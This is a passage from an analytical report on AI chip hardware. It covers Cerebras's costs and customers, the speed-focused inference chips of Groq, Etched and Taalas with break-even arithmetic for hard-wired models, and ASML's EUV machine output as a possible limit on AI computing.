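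Peak arithmetic speed per kilowatt gives a rough comparison of energy use. The CS-3 wafer provides about 0.6 petaflops per kilowatt. A Rubin GPU would provide about 3.5 with 16-bit numbers, assuming its speed falls to a quarter of the 4-bit figure and allowing for the rest of the data centre's power use. Rubin's newer node explains part of the gap. But a GPU that serves a few users very quickly leaves most of its arithmetic units waiting for memory, so Rubin is more efficient only when it can process many requests together. Cerebras also claims up to ten times more throughput per watt for the CS-4 than for the CS-3. Doubling both speed and power would not improve throughput per watt, so almost all of the gain would have to come from the new links and from sharing work with other chips.

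The wafer accounts for a small part of the system's cost. Xie and colleagues estimate that the components of a CS-3 and its server cost about $450,000, up from $350,000 before memory prices rose. The server uses 6 TB of ordinary DRAM to store KV caches, so Cerebras has avoided the HBM shortage but still pays higher prices because of the wider memory shortage. Xie and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, whose founder gave a favourable quote for the CS-4 announcement, though their analysis is often critical.

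The value of speed depends on the customer. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a fast version of its Claude Opus 4.6 model that was supposed to run 2.5 times faster. SemiAnalysis spent 80% of its AI budget on the fast version in April. People who use AI to write code may pay enough to make up for the wafer's poor total throughput, but someone processing millions of documents overnight has no reason to pay extra for speed.

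### A few very large customers

Venture capital funded Cerebras in its first years. *Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI* (Hornstein, Roof and Weinberg) reports that the company took five years to deliver its first chips. Its revenue rose from $24.6 million in 2022 to $78.7 million in 2023, $290.3 million in 2024 and $510 million in 2025.

Most of that growth came from the United Arab Emirates. G42, an Emirati technology group, provided 85% of revenue in 2024. In 2025 G42's share fell to 24%, but the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi provided another 62%. Cerebras treats the two as related parties, so its dependence on them had not fallen.

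This dependence complicated Cerebras's plans to go public. The company filed for a listing in September 2024, and the US government then scrutinised its relationship with G42. Cerebras withdrew the filing in October 2025, days after raising $1.1 billion privately at a valuation of $8.1 billion, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused chip developer Cerebras Systems withdraws estimated $800 million IPO* (2025).

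In December 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras over three years, in a deal worth more than $20 billion. OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion, which Cerebras can repay in computing capacity, and received the right to buy up to 33.4 million shares for almost nothing. Most of these shares depend on how much capacity Cerebras delivers and how much OpenAI buys. All the shares together would be worth about $6.2 billion at the later listing price, so getting them would amount to a large discount for OpenAI. OpenAI is Cerebras's main future customer, its lender and possibly one of its largest shareholders, so trouble at OpenAI would hurt Cerebras in several ways.

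The listing went ahead on 14 May 2026 and raised $6.4 billion, which Cerebras (2026) called the largest ever for a semiconductor company. The shares sold for $185 and closed at $311.07 on the first day, according to Morningstar's *Cerebras sees blockbuster demand, setting stage for US AI IPO frenzy*. By 12 November they had fallen to about $98. They rose about 17% the next day, after Cerebras forecast adjusted revenue of $940 million to $960 million for 2026 and repeated its plan to triple revenue in 2027.

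At the end of September, Cerebras's customers had committed to future purchases of $26.1 billion, about 27 times the revenue the company expects this year. OpenAI made most of these commitments, although Cerebras has since signed up Microsoft and Oracle. Third-quarter revenue grew 55% to $210.8 million, but only because cloud services revenue more than tripled. Hardware sales fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Rallies 13% After-Hours* (2026).

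Deliveries to OpenAI are late. CNA's *Cerebras shares surge as profit surprise, forecast raise ease AI spending worries* (2026) reports that Andrew Feldman, the chief executive, blamed shortages of land and power, not chip manufacturing. This is plausible, because at 25 kilowatts each, 750 megawatts would run at most 30,000 wafers over the whole contract, about as many as TSMC makes on N3 in five days. The same electricity would run about 300,000 Rubin GPUs, which need some 90 million gigabytes of HBM and a place in TSMC's packaging queue. Cerebras needs neither. In August Cerebras (2026) said its manufacturing capacity would grow more than tenfold this year. Data-centre capacity is its harder problem, and it has contracts for 700 megawatts by the end of 2027.

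### Older than the boom

Cerebras designed its processor before AI spending created a market for it. The founders date their bet on a new kind of processor to 2015. They presented the first wafer in 2019, delivered systems in 2020 and had a second generation on sale in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. In their letter in the prospectus, they acknowledge that in those years "the market wasn't ready". The early customers were mostly supercomputing centres and life-science companies, and Cerebras didn't open its service for running language models until August 2024.

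The venture capitalists who funded Cerebras's first wafers were also betting on AI, but with far less money than the industry is spending now. Without the later boom, Cerebras might well have run out of money, since its gross margin was only 12% in 2022. AI spending has therefore probably kept an unusual design in production and greatly increased its output.

AI spending hasn't made Cerebras release new wafers faster. The third generation came out in 2024, and the next is due with the CS-5 system in summer 2027, a longer gap than either of the previous two. The SRAM on each wafer grew from 18 GB in the first generation to 40 GB in the second, but only to 44 GB in the third. SRAM cells have barely shrunk since the 5 nm process, so Cerebras would have to give up cores to add much more memory.

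Cerebras plans to stack DRAM on top of the wafer in the CS-6, the system after next. Xie and colleagues doubt the timing, because nobody has bonded a second wafer on to a working chip of this size, and heat and bending are already hard to manage with one wafer. If the stacking works, Cerebras will have more memory close to its cores, but it will have to buy wafers in the DRAM market, which its SRAM design has mostly let it avoid.

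## Chips narrowed to running language models: Groq, Etched and Taalas

Groq, Etched and Taalas gained speed by removing abilities that a GPU has, whereas Cerebras gained it by surrounding programmable cores with SRAM. A GPU can handle graphics, weather forecasts and almost any neural network, but that flexibility uses much of its silicon and energy. Groq's chip follows a schedule that software fixes in advance, Etched built its chip for one type of network, and Taalas's chip runs a single model. Groq and Taalas also use manufacturing processes several years older than the N3 process used for Nvidia's Rubin, so most of their gains can't come from smaller transistors.

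| | Groq | Etched | Taalas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Timing of every operation | Type of neural network | The model and its weights |
| Process | GlobalFoundries 14 nm | TSMC N4P | TSMC N6 |
| Where the weights sit | SRAM | HBM, in the 2024 design | The chip's own wiring |
| Flexibility left | Any model the compiler can schedule | Transformers, and at least one other type | One model, with small adjustments |
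| Status in late 2026 | Cloud service; Nvidia unveiled a system based on it in March | First racks reportedly shipped | Online demonstration; no product date |

### Groq: a timetable for every operation

While a GPU runs, its schedulers select which piece of work goes next, its caches keep copies of data the program may need again, and its memory requests wait in queues. The time data takes to arrive therefore varies, and the chip needs extra circuits to handle this. This design is worthwhile when programs are unpredictable, but a language model does nearly the same calculations in the same order for every token.

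Groq's processor, the LPU (language processing unit), has no caches or hardware schedulers, and reading its SRAM always takes a known number of clock cycles. The compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions, can therefore schedule every instruction and data transfer, within and between chips, to the clock cycle, so the arithmetic units don't wait for late data.

Groq keeps the weights in SRAM on the processor die, which avoids most of the memory-bandwidth limit. The first LPU reads its SRAM at about 80 terabytes a second, more than three times the bandwidth of Rubin's HBM, although its 14 nm process dates from the mid-2010s. According to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026), an H100 must serve 148 users at once before its arithmetic units are fully busy, while an LPU needs two. These figures are for a model with 4-bit weights that uses all of them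 for every token.

The drawback is limited capacity. Each LPU has only 230 MB of SRAM, so DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion weights, would need about 1,700 chips at 4-bit precision just to hold the weights. Yuan and Long's paper promotes a rival chip with cheap ordinary memory, but this calculation is simple division. Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-R1 also suit a fixed timetable less well, because the weights each token needs are only determined while the model is running.

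Groq, previously valued at close to $7 billion, signed a non-exclusive licensing agreement with Nvidia on 24 December 2025, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025). CNBC reported that Nvidia was buying the company for $20 billion in cash. Neither company commented on that figure, according to The American Bazaar. Groq's founder Jonathan Ross, its president and other employees moved to Nvidia, while Groq stayed formally independent under a new chief executive and kept its cloud service. Nvidia gained use of the technology and hired many of the people who understood it, through a deal that may attract less antitrust scrutiny than a takeover.

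In March 2026 Nvidia unveiled an AI system built on Groq's technology, according to Outlook Business' *AMD To Acquire Chip Startup Taalas To Boost AI Inference Capabilities*. Three months is far too short to design a chip, so the system must have relied heavily on work Groq had already done. Nvidia's GPUs could make up for the LPU's small memory by processing the prompts while the LPUs write the answers, much as AMD's GPUs now do for Cerebras.

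### Etched: one type of network

A transformer is a stack of similar layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every token use information from earlier tokens, and large matrix multiplications transform the result. A chip that only has to run transformers can fit more multipliers by leaving out much of the circuitry that lets a GPU switch between unrelated programs.

Etched announced such a chip, Sohu, in 2024. It said Sohu could not run the recommendation models behind Instagram's advertisements, the protein-folding model AlphaFold 2, or older image generators. In exchange, Etched projected more than 500,000 tokens a second on Llama 70B from a server with eight chips, though it made this projection well before it had working silicon.

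The projection was ambitious even for a specialised chip. A language model does about two operations per weight for each token, so 500,000 tokens a second on a 70-billion-weight model takes 70 petaflops, or nearly 9 per chip. That is almost twice the peak 8-bit speed of Nvidia's B200, and GPUs rarely run close to their peak. Sohu would need far more multipliers than a B200 and would have to keep nearly all of them busy. The 500,000 is also the total for all users, not the speed each user would get.

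The chip that Etched actually built is apparently less narrow. Converge Digest reports that the company's systems run Mamba as well as DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models. Mamba, which is not a transformer, passes a compact summary of the text from one token to the next. It belongs to a family related to the recurrent networks that Etched said in 2024 its chip could not run. Etched may have made the design more flexible after other kinds of layer began to appear in language models. That would be sensible, but it weakens the original argument for giving up flexibility.

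Etched also saves energy by running its transistors at low voltage. The energy a transistor needs to switch rises with the square of its voltage, so cutting the voltage from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would roughly halve that energy. Transistors also switch more slowly at low voltage, but a chip can offset this with more multipliers. Etched calls its version low-voltage inference, where inference means running a finished model. The saving doesn't depend on a new node, but Etched uses N4P, a refined version of TSMC's 5 nm process, so it has less need than Groq or Taalas to show that old nodes are good enough.

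Etched's first chips worked without a corrected second version, and the company had a cluster running within 40 days, according to *Partnering with Etched* by Sequoia Capital, an investor in Etched. Sequoia also credits Etched with the best trade-off between speed and total output. By the end of June 2026, Etched had raised about $800 million and signed contracts worth more than $1 billion, but had named no customers and released no independent benchmarks, according to eWeek's *Etched's AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* (2026). It planned to start shipping in the summer.

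The only later news comes from an unsigned post, *AI Chip Startup Etched Reaches $21B Valuation, Ships First Racks*, which reports that Etched raised a further $700 million at a $21 billion valuation, up from $5 billion in December 2025. It says the first racks went to the trading firm Jane Street, which led the funding round. A trading firm has an obvious use for fast answers, but because Jane Street is also an investor, its use of the racks is weaker evidence of demand than an outside buyer's would be.

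### Taalas: a model in the wiring

Even a chip that keeps its weights in SRAM has to read them again for every token. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* that these reads take most of the chip's power, because reading SRAM typically uses several times as much energy as the arithmetic. Taalas, founded in Toronto in 2023, avoids these reads by building the weights into the chip's circuits.

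Taalas's first chip, HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. It stores the weights in read-only memory, where the presence or absence of a metal connection represents a bit. The masks used in manufacturing set these connections permanently. Ljubisa Bajic, the chief executive, told The Next Platform (*Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, 2026) that one transistor can store a 4-bit weight and multiply by it, but he would not explain how.

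Liu and colleagues describe one way of putting weights into wires, and it gives an idea of why this saves so much space. A 4-bit weight can have only 16 values. If several inputs have the same weight a, the chip can add them first and multiply once:

a·x₁ + a·x₂ + a·x₃ = a·(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

In OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B, each output of a layer may combine 2,880 inputs. An ordinary design uses 2,880 multipliers for this. Liu and colleagues instead run a wire from each input to one of 16 regions, one for each possible weight, so each output needs only 16 multipliers. The model's weights are stored entirely in the wiring. Taalas may well use a different method, as XPU.pub's *Taalas Accelerates AI Differently* suggests that it combines standard blocks of logic with read-only memory.

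HC1 has 53 billion transistors on 815 mm², close to the reticle limit. Its 8 billion weights use a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit formats. Storing them in SRAM would take 144 billion transistors even at 3 bits each, nearly three times as many as the whole chip has. HC1, made on N6, a version of TSMC's 7 nm process, holds all the weights and still has room for arithmetic and some SRAM. The SRAM stores the KV cache and adapters, small add-on sets of weights that let a customer adjust the model's behaviour without replacing it.

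Taalas changes only two metal layers for each new model. The transistors stay the same, and the company can reuse most of the masks. Taalas says it can go from a finished model to working cards in two months. *Ankhdjet* (2026) applies the same idea with an open-source tool that turns weights into chip layouts. Its designs, for models whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, passed the final layout checks for a 130 nm process, which is much older than the one Taalas uses.

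### Speed on the same small model

The best available comparison uses Llama 3.1 8B. Every figure is the speed that one user sees.

| System | Tokens per second | Source of the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 230 | Nvidia |
| Groq | 609 | Artificial Analysis |
| Cerebras | 1,936 | Artificial Analysis |
| Taalas HC1 | about 17,000 | Taalas |

heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reached almost 16,000 tokens a second with Taalas's public chatbot, so the speed is real. HC1 is one chip with a 200-watt card, whereas Groq would need at least 35 chips to hold the model at one byte per weight. Cerebras uses a wafer with 57 times HC1's silicon area, made on a newer node.

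The comparison favors HC1 in two ways. First, HC1 runs a coarser version of the model, and Bajic acknowledges in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that its answers are somewhat worse than those from a GPU. Second, the H200 figure is the speed for one user, which leaves out most of the GPU's capacity to serve many users at once. At two operations per token for each of the model's 8 billion weights, the H200's arithmetic units could in theory produce about 62,000 tokens a second across all users. No real system gets near that, but HC1's 74-fold lead in speed for one user doesn't mean it produces 74 times as many tokens in total. Taalas also claims that HC1 costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power, but no outsider has confirmed either figure.

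### When a hard-wired chip pays for itself

A hard-wired chip has a large fixed cost, mostly for design and masks, and it is worth that cost only if the saving on each token adds up quickly enough. The basic rule is simple:

months to break even = design and mask cost / (saving per token × tokens per month)

The answer has to be shorter than the time before users want a better model.

Liu and colleagues estimate that hard-wiring gpt-oss 120B in the obvious way on a 5 nm process would take over 200 different sets of masks, at a fixed cost of about $6 billion. Their method needs only 16 chips, which share 60 of the roughly 70 masks each one needs, including all the expensive EUV masks. They estimate that the first design would cost $184 million and each later update of the weights $44.3 million. Nobody has built the system, and its speed of about 250,000 tokens a second comes from simulation.

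A company that served 100 trillion tokens a month, or about 3,300 a day for each of a billion people, would save $10 million a month if each million tokens cost it $0.10 less. At that rate, the first design, at $184 million, would pay for itself in 18.4 months, and an update, at $44 million, in 4.4 months.

| Each model stays in use for | Result |
|---|---|
| 12 months | $87 million ahead after three years |
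| 12 months, but the chips arrive two months late | $27 million ahead after three years |
| 6 months | Breaks even after about four and a half years |
| 4 months | Never breaks even |

The first chip alone loses money if its model lasts only a year. The investment pays off because the company can reuse the expensive part of the design. Taalas also depends on this reuse, changing two layers and keeping the rest.

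The $0.10 GPU cost is an assumption, and probably too high. Yuan and Long estimate that a well-used cluster of 96 GPUs runs DeepSeek-R1 for $0.26 per million tokens. But gpt-oss 120B uses only about 5 billion weights for each token, compared with 37 billion for DeepSeek-R1, so it costs less to run on GPUs and a hard-wired chip would save less. At $0.05, the company would be $93 million behind after three years with a new model each year. Liu and colleagues are more optimistic, estimating that hard-wired chips would produce 8.6 times as much output per dollar as H100 clusters over three years, including yearly updates. But their headline comparison assumes that an H100 produces only 45 tokens a second on gpt-oss 120B. Cloud services deliver several times that to a single user, and more in total when serving many users at once.

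Masks and design make up nearly all of the cost in this calculation, so a hard-wired chip suits a company with enormous demand for one model. About 150 of the simulated systems could produce 100 trillion tokens a month, and their chips have a combined area of only 28 wafers. Even if waste and idle time multiplied that by ten, the wafers would cost only about $6 million at Cerebras's price of $20,000 each.

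Making chips for smaller models on older processes costs much less. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) estimates that a set of masks at 28 nm costs $2 million to $3 million, and that hardware for a 7-billion-weight model would cost $415 per unit if a company made 10,000 units and $190 if it made 100,000. The per-unit estimates are optimistic because they include only one set of masks, although each unit contains eight small dies with different weights.

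A chip that can run many language models can recover its design cost much more easily. *Chiplet Cloud* (2023) estimated that designing a chip at 7 nm would cost about $35 million and that running ChatGPT on GPUs cost $255 million a year. A chip that cut the cost per token by a factor of 1.14 would have recovered its design cost within a year and could then have run later models.

### Whether the model outlives the chip

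Taalas launched HC1 in February 2026 with Llama 3.1 8B, a model from July 2024. In *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, Willison (2026) took the gap as a sign that putting a model on silicon takes a long time. Some of the delay came from developing the technology, and Bajic says he chose Llama because it was small and openly available. A second model would test the two-month promise. Taalas expected to have a mid-sized model in its laboratory in the spring and a frontier model on its next generation of chips, HC2, in the winter. In late November, Tech.eu's *AMD acquires AI chip startup Taalas for $2.9B* (2026) still described only the Llama 3.1 8B chip, which it called a demonstrator.

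The Next Platform argues that the time between major models is getting longer and that people get attached to the ones they use. OpenAI did find such attachment when it moved its customers to GPT-5, but it then went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 in about a year, which doesn't support the claim that major models are coming further apart. Models that do a fixed job well enough, such as transcription or sorting customer messages, are better candidates for hard-wiring because a newer model brings little benefit.

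A model's size is a harder problem for Taalas than its age. HC1 holds 8 billion weights, and Taalas expects its next generation to hold 20 billion per chip. A model with a trillion weights would then need 50 chips, each wired differently, and 100 new masks at two per chip. Mixture-of-experts models can also waste hard-wired silicon because they use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 6%, so the circuits for the rest would sit idle unless requests from many users used them.

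Software is a larger obstacle for Groq and Etched than for Taalas. Programmers have spent well over a decade writing and tuning code for Nvidia's GPUs, and a company with a new chip has to reproduce the part its customers need. Groq's compiler must also plan every cycle of each new model it supports. Taalas has very little to program, because most of what software controls on a GPU is fixed in its chips' wiring.

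These limits may be worth accepting if customers will pay more for speed, and Anthropic's sixfold price for a faster Claude suggests that some will. In the break-even example, a surcharge of $1 per million tokens on a tenth of the traffic would bring in another $10 million a month. That would match the cost saving and halve the time needed to recover the design cost. Fast answers are probably easier to sell than cheap ones, because a large operator can already run GPUs cheaply by serving thousands of people at once.

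### What AI money bought

AMD announced in August 2026 that it would buy Taalas. It completed the purchase on 17 November for about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, according to *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). Up to $1.4 billion of that depends on conditions Taalas has yet to meet, which suggests AMD was unsure how well the technology would scale. Taalas had raised about $219 million and spent only $30 million by the time it launched HC1.

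AMD (2026) plans to combine Taalas's technology with its Instinct GPUs. The company has not announced which products will use the technology or when they will go on sale, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026). One possible use is speculative decoding, in which a small hard-wired model would guess tokens for a large model running on the GPUs. The small model would not have to be the newest, as long as its guesses were usually right.

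AI investment made some of these designs arrive sooner. Groq was founded in 2016, before the boom, and Etched says it bet on transformers in 2022, but Taalas started after ChatGPT's release and had a working chip in about two and a half years. A new design on an existing node avoids most of the five to seven years TSMC needs to develop a new node, so investment can produce results much sooner.

These chips have added very little computing capacity so far. HC1 and Groq's first LPU need no HBM or CoWoS packaging, and they are made on older processes that avoid TSMC's crowded N3 lines, so in principle such chips could add capacity that GPUs can't. But Etched's contracts, for example, totalled only a little over $1 billion by June 2026, about 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in a single quarter.

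## Lithography: the machines that money cannot quickly multiply

Nvidia's accelerators, the latest HBM and the most advanced processors from Intel and Samsung all depend on EUV lithography, though Groq's first chip uses an older process that does not. Every EUV machine in commercial use comes from one Dutch company, ASML. ASML plans to build about two and a half times as many in 2028 as it did in 2025, but its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has said that this will not be enough.

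### How a machine prints a layer

The narrowest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

line width = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25. Take k as 0.3. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older kind, use a wavelength of 193 nm and an NA of up to 1.35, which gives lines 43 nm wide. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so even an NA of 0.33 gives lines of 12 nm. A fab can get finer patterns from a DUV machine by dividing a layer among several exposures, but each one adds cost and another chance of misalignment.

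Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, explained in a March 2026 podcast interview how the machine makes its light. It drops tiny beads of molten tin and hits each one three times with a laser. The first two pulses spread the bead into the right shape, and the third heats it until it gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects at most about 70% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections. The machine's speed therefore depends heavily on the power of its light source.

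The light bounces off a mask that holds the pattern for one layer, and more mirrors shrink the image onto the wafer. The mask and wafer move quickly in opposite directions while the light sweeps across an area of 26 by 33 mm, the reticle limit. The wafer then moves to the next area. Patel puts the acceleration at about nine times gravity, and successive layers must align to within about 3 nm.

ASML had EUV working in some form in the early 2010s and needed another five to seven years to get it into mass production. Nikon and Canon, the two Japanese makers of lithography machines, never brought an EUV machine to market. A newcomer would also need ASML's suppliers, which numbered more than 700 in 2022, about 200 of them critical, according to Tom's Hardware's *Litho Machine Maker Could Be Major Chip Bottleneck Until 2024*.

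### Output since 2020

The table covers ordinary EUV machines. The figures to 2025 come from Asia Today's *WSJ 분석, 극자외선 노광장비 세계 유일 공급사 ASML의 생산 계획과 변수* (2026), a Korean summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The later figures follow from plans ASML (2026) published in July.

| Year | EUV machines |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 31 |
| 2021 | 42 |
| 2022 | 40 |
| 2023 | 53 |
| 2024 | 42 |
| 2025 | 44 |
| 2026 | about 65 |
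| 2027 | about 85 (planned) |
| 2028 | about 110 (under study) |

AI demand is behind the rise of nearly 50% in 2026, but ASML had planned for more capacity before the boom. In November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, it planned capacity for 90 EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026, according to Evertiq's *ASLM plans to adjust capacity to meet future demand*. On current plans it will pass that number in 2028, about two years late. Chipmakers cut their investment in the slump that began in 2022, so ASML had no reason to fill the capacity it had planned.

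That history also helps explain why ASML is cautious now. In 2022 its then chief executive, Peter Wennink, said output would have to grow 50% a year to keep up with demand, but two years later EUV output fell. ASML now asks for down payments that its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, calls "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels. It is also holding back from accepting orders that customers want to place for 2029 and 2030, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026).

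### What holds production back

Patel blames the suppliers. The light source comes from San Diego, the moving stage for the mask from Connecticut, and the mirrors from the German company Zeiss. He thinks fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on the mirrors. They are so specialised that the company cannot quickly replace them or add more. In 2022 Wennink said that one set of Zeiss optics could take up to 12 months to make.

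ASML disagrees, and in October 2026 Fouquet told investors that its suppliers, including Zeiss, were not the limiting factor. JPMorgan analysts had left a meeting with Dassen a month earlier with the same view, and named the speed of EUV assembly as the limit, according to Sterling in *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools*. ASML's account is easier to believe because the company was admitting that its own factory was the slow part, though a company might play down trouble at its suppliers to calm investors.

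Assembly takes months and a lot of clean-room space. ASML builds and tests each machine, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on several planes and reassembles it there. *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the company has added clean rooms in the United States, Germany and South Korea, but the first phase of its new site in Eindhoven will not open until 2029. Trained workers are scarce too. ASML and its suppliers have already hired most of the suitable people in the southern Netherlands, so ASML recruits from universities and abroad to avoid taking its suppliers' staff.

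ASML expects to invest about $2.2 billion in property and equipment in 2026, while its net income in the third quarter alone was $5.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). It could invest several times as much and still make a profit. Time, people and the fear of another slump seem to limit its expansion more than money does.

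ASML can raise its customers' output faster by speeding up each machine. A new model due in early 2027 should process up to 260 wafers an hour, up from 230. If all 85 machines planned for 2027 were the new model, the printing capacity ASML ships would rise by 48% instead of 31%. ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in fabs, and these upgrades need no new building.

### Machines per gigawatt

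Patel's interview contains the inputs for an estimate of how much EUV equipment AI needs. One gigawatt of data-centre capacity filled with Nvidia's Rubin systems takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM. A 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, so the first group needs

55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million passes

Patel puts the total at about 2 million. If a 5 nm wafer needs about 14 passes, the remainder works out at roughly five for each DRAM wafer, so memory accounts for about 40% of the EUV work. He assumes that a machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. In a year it therefore makes

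75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000 passes

and a gigawatt a year takes 2,000,000 / 590,000, or about 3.4 machines. Patel rounds this to 3.5. The machines are not used up, so the same ones can supply another gigawatt the following year.

Two of his inputs are open to question. Krish Sankar of TD Cowen, whose Terafab estimates LaPedus relayed, assumed about 30% fewer wafers of both kinds per gigawatt. The second input, 75 wafers an hour, is about a third of the 230 that ASML advertises. Dense layers need a larger dose of light than ASML uses for its rating, so the true figure must be well below 230, though perhaps not as low as 75.

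| Wafers per gigawatt | Wafers per hour | Machines per gigawatt a year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | 75 | 3.4 |
| Sankar | 75 | 2.4 |
| Patel | 230 | 1.1 |

At 3.4 machines per gigawatt, the 65 machines ASML builds in 2026 could add about 19 gigawatts to the world's yearly output of AI hardware if all of them made AI chips, and the 110 planned for 2028 could add about 32. Patel estimates that the machines needed for one gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, and the finished data centre about $50 billion. AI companies could therefore pay several times the current price for a machine with little effect on their total costs.

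Patel said in March that ASML had never raised prices by more than its machines had improved. The company has since finished negotiating "value-based" prices with its main customers, which will start to affect its results in 2027.

### Whether EUV will cap AI

Patel expects EUV to become the main limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029. Fabs already have 250 to 300 EUV machines, and he estimates that ASML's yearly output will bring the total to about 700 by the end of 2030. He calculates that those machines could support 200 gigawatts of new AI hardware a year if chipmakers used them for nothing else. OpenAI's Sam Altman has talked about wanting about 52 gigawatts a year by then, and Musk has talked about wanting 100.

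Patel's claim that supply could hardly respond already looks too strong. He thought ASML would make a little over 100 machines a year by the end of the decade even if it expanded very aggressively. Four months later, ASML was studying output of 110 for 2028, and it is now seeking perhaps a dozen more. His forecast total changes little, though, because if output then stayed at 110, there would be about 730 machines by the end of 2030.

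AI's share of that total is harder to predict. The energy-data firm Enverus estimates that AI used 20–25% of all EUV passes in 2025 and will use about 30% in 2030 (summarised in Haubert, 2026, *The Binding Constraint*). With 730 machines, a 30% share would supply about 65 gigawatts a year by Patel's arithmetic, roughly three times what Sankar's figures imply for 2026. Enverus forecasts only 25 gigawatts, within a range of 18 to 35. That forecast would require eight or nine machines per gigawatt and is barely more than Sankar's estimate for 2026, so it is probably too low.

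Patel also says that phone and PC makers have no more capacity to give up. This is hard to reconcile with Enverus's figure, which implies that about three-quarters of EUV passes in 2025 went to something other than AI. AI companies can outbid phone makers for capacity, as they have for memory. That would make phones more expensive, but it would postpone the cap.

TSMC was much calmer in July, when its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said the company works with toolmakers well in advance, and so "we do not foresee any bottlenecks to our capacity expansion plans", according to TSMC's transcript. In October he described the supply of equipment as tight but kept the spending plan unchanged, as 张 reports. The day before Huang's October remarks, Fouquet told analysts that raising output by 30% in 2027 and another 30% in 2028 would not meet demand, according to The Korea Times' *Securing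 equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (2026).

Huang and Patel can both be right, because Huang was talking about TSMC's own plans and Patel was talking about the whole industry at the end of the decade. TSMC, a longtime and very large customer, ordered its machines early. It also plans less capacity than its customers want, so it can have all the machines it asked for while the industry as a whole is short of them.

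The shortage will most affect buyers who want machines at short notice. Delivery usually takes 18 months to two years, so when an AI company offers to buy EUV machines for a memory maker, the purchase can't add capacity before 2028. SK hynix and Samsung both need machines for their new fabs at Yongin, which are due to start in late 2027 and 2029 respectively. Terafab is at the back of the queue. Sankar estimates that a scaled-up version would need about 350 EUV machines, more than three years of ASML's planned 2028 output. About 200 of them would be High-NA machines, and ASML planned in 2022 to be able to make 20 of those a year by 2027 or 2028.

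The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that limits on chip production are unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at their current pace before 2030, if investment continues. This is consistent with a cap on total computing because one company can keep enlarging its training runs, at least for a few years, by taking a bigger share of the world's chips.

### High-NA: Intel now, TSMC in 2030

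High-NA machines raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which by the formula above reduces the narrowest line from 12 nm to about 7 nm. A layer that takes two or three passes on an ordinary EUV machine may then need only one. But a High-NA machine costs more than $400 million, while ASML's EUV machines sold for an average of about $270 million in the third quarter. At equal speed, each High-NA pass has to replace at least one and a half ordinary passes to be worth the cost, so layers that need only one ordinary pass are cheaper to print on ordinary machines.

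The optics also halve the area of each exposure, to about 430 mm². A Rubin die of 800 mm² no longer fits in one exposure, so the manufacturer would have to join two exposures precisely in the middle of a working circuit, or the designer would have to split the die. Intel is affected much less because it builds its processors from small tiles. TSMC makes most of the world's large accelerator dies, and Wei told investors in July that the company includes the smaller area in its cost calculations.

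Intel is the first chipmaker to use High-NA machines for a high-volume logic product. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that in July Intel began shipping some Panther Lake processors with certain 18A layers printed on High-NA machines in Oregon, at yields that match those from ordinary EUV machines. This shows that High-NA works in a real factory, and it frees some of Intel's ordinary machines. It doesn't show that High-NA makes a better chip, because Intel can print the same layers on either kind of machine. That test will come with 14A in 2028. Intel has a reason to adopt High-NA early, since its much-delayed 10 nm node relied on multiple DUV exposures.

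Samsung plans to use High-NA for DRAM in 2028 and for logic later. TSMC said in April that it had no plans to use it in volume production through at least 2029 (Brown, 2026, *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap*). In October Wei gave a date of 2030, when he expects the technology to be close to mature and its cost to suit volume production. He plans to move from today's 6-inch masks to 12-inch ones in 2031. The larger masks would restore the full exposure area, so the date makes sense for a company whose best customers want the largest possible dies.

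Wei denied that waiting puts TSMC at a disadvantage, and he is probably right as long as ordinary EUV can print A14 and its successors. But TSMC's extra exposures use up machine time, which will be scarce in 2028.

### Huawei: money without EUV

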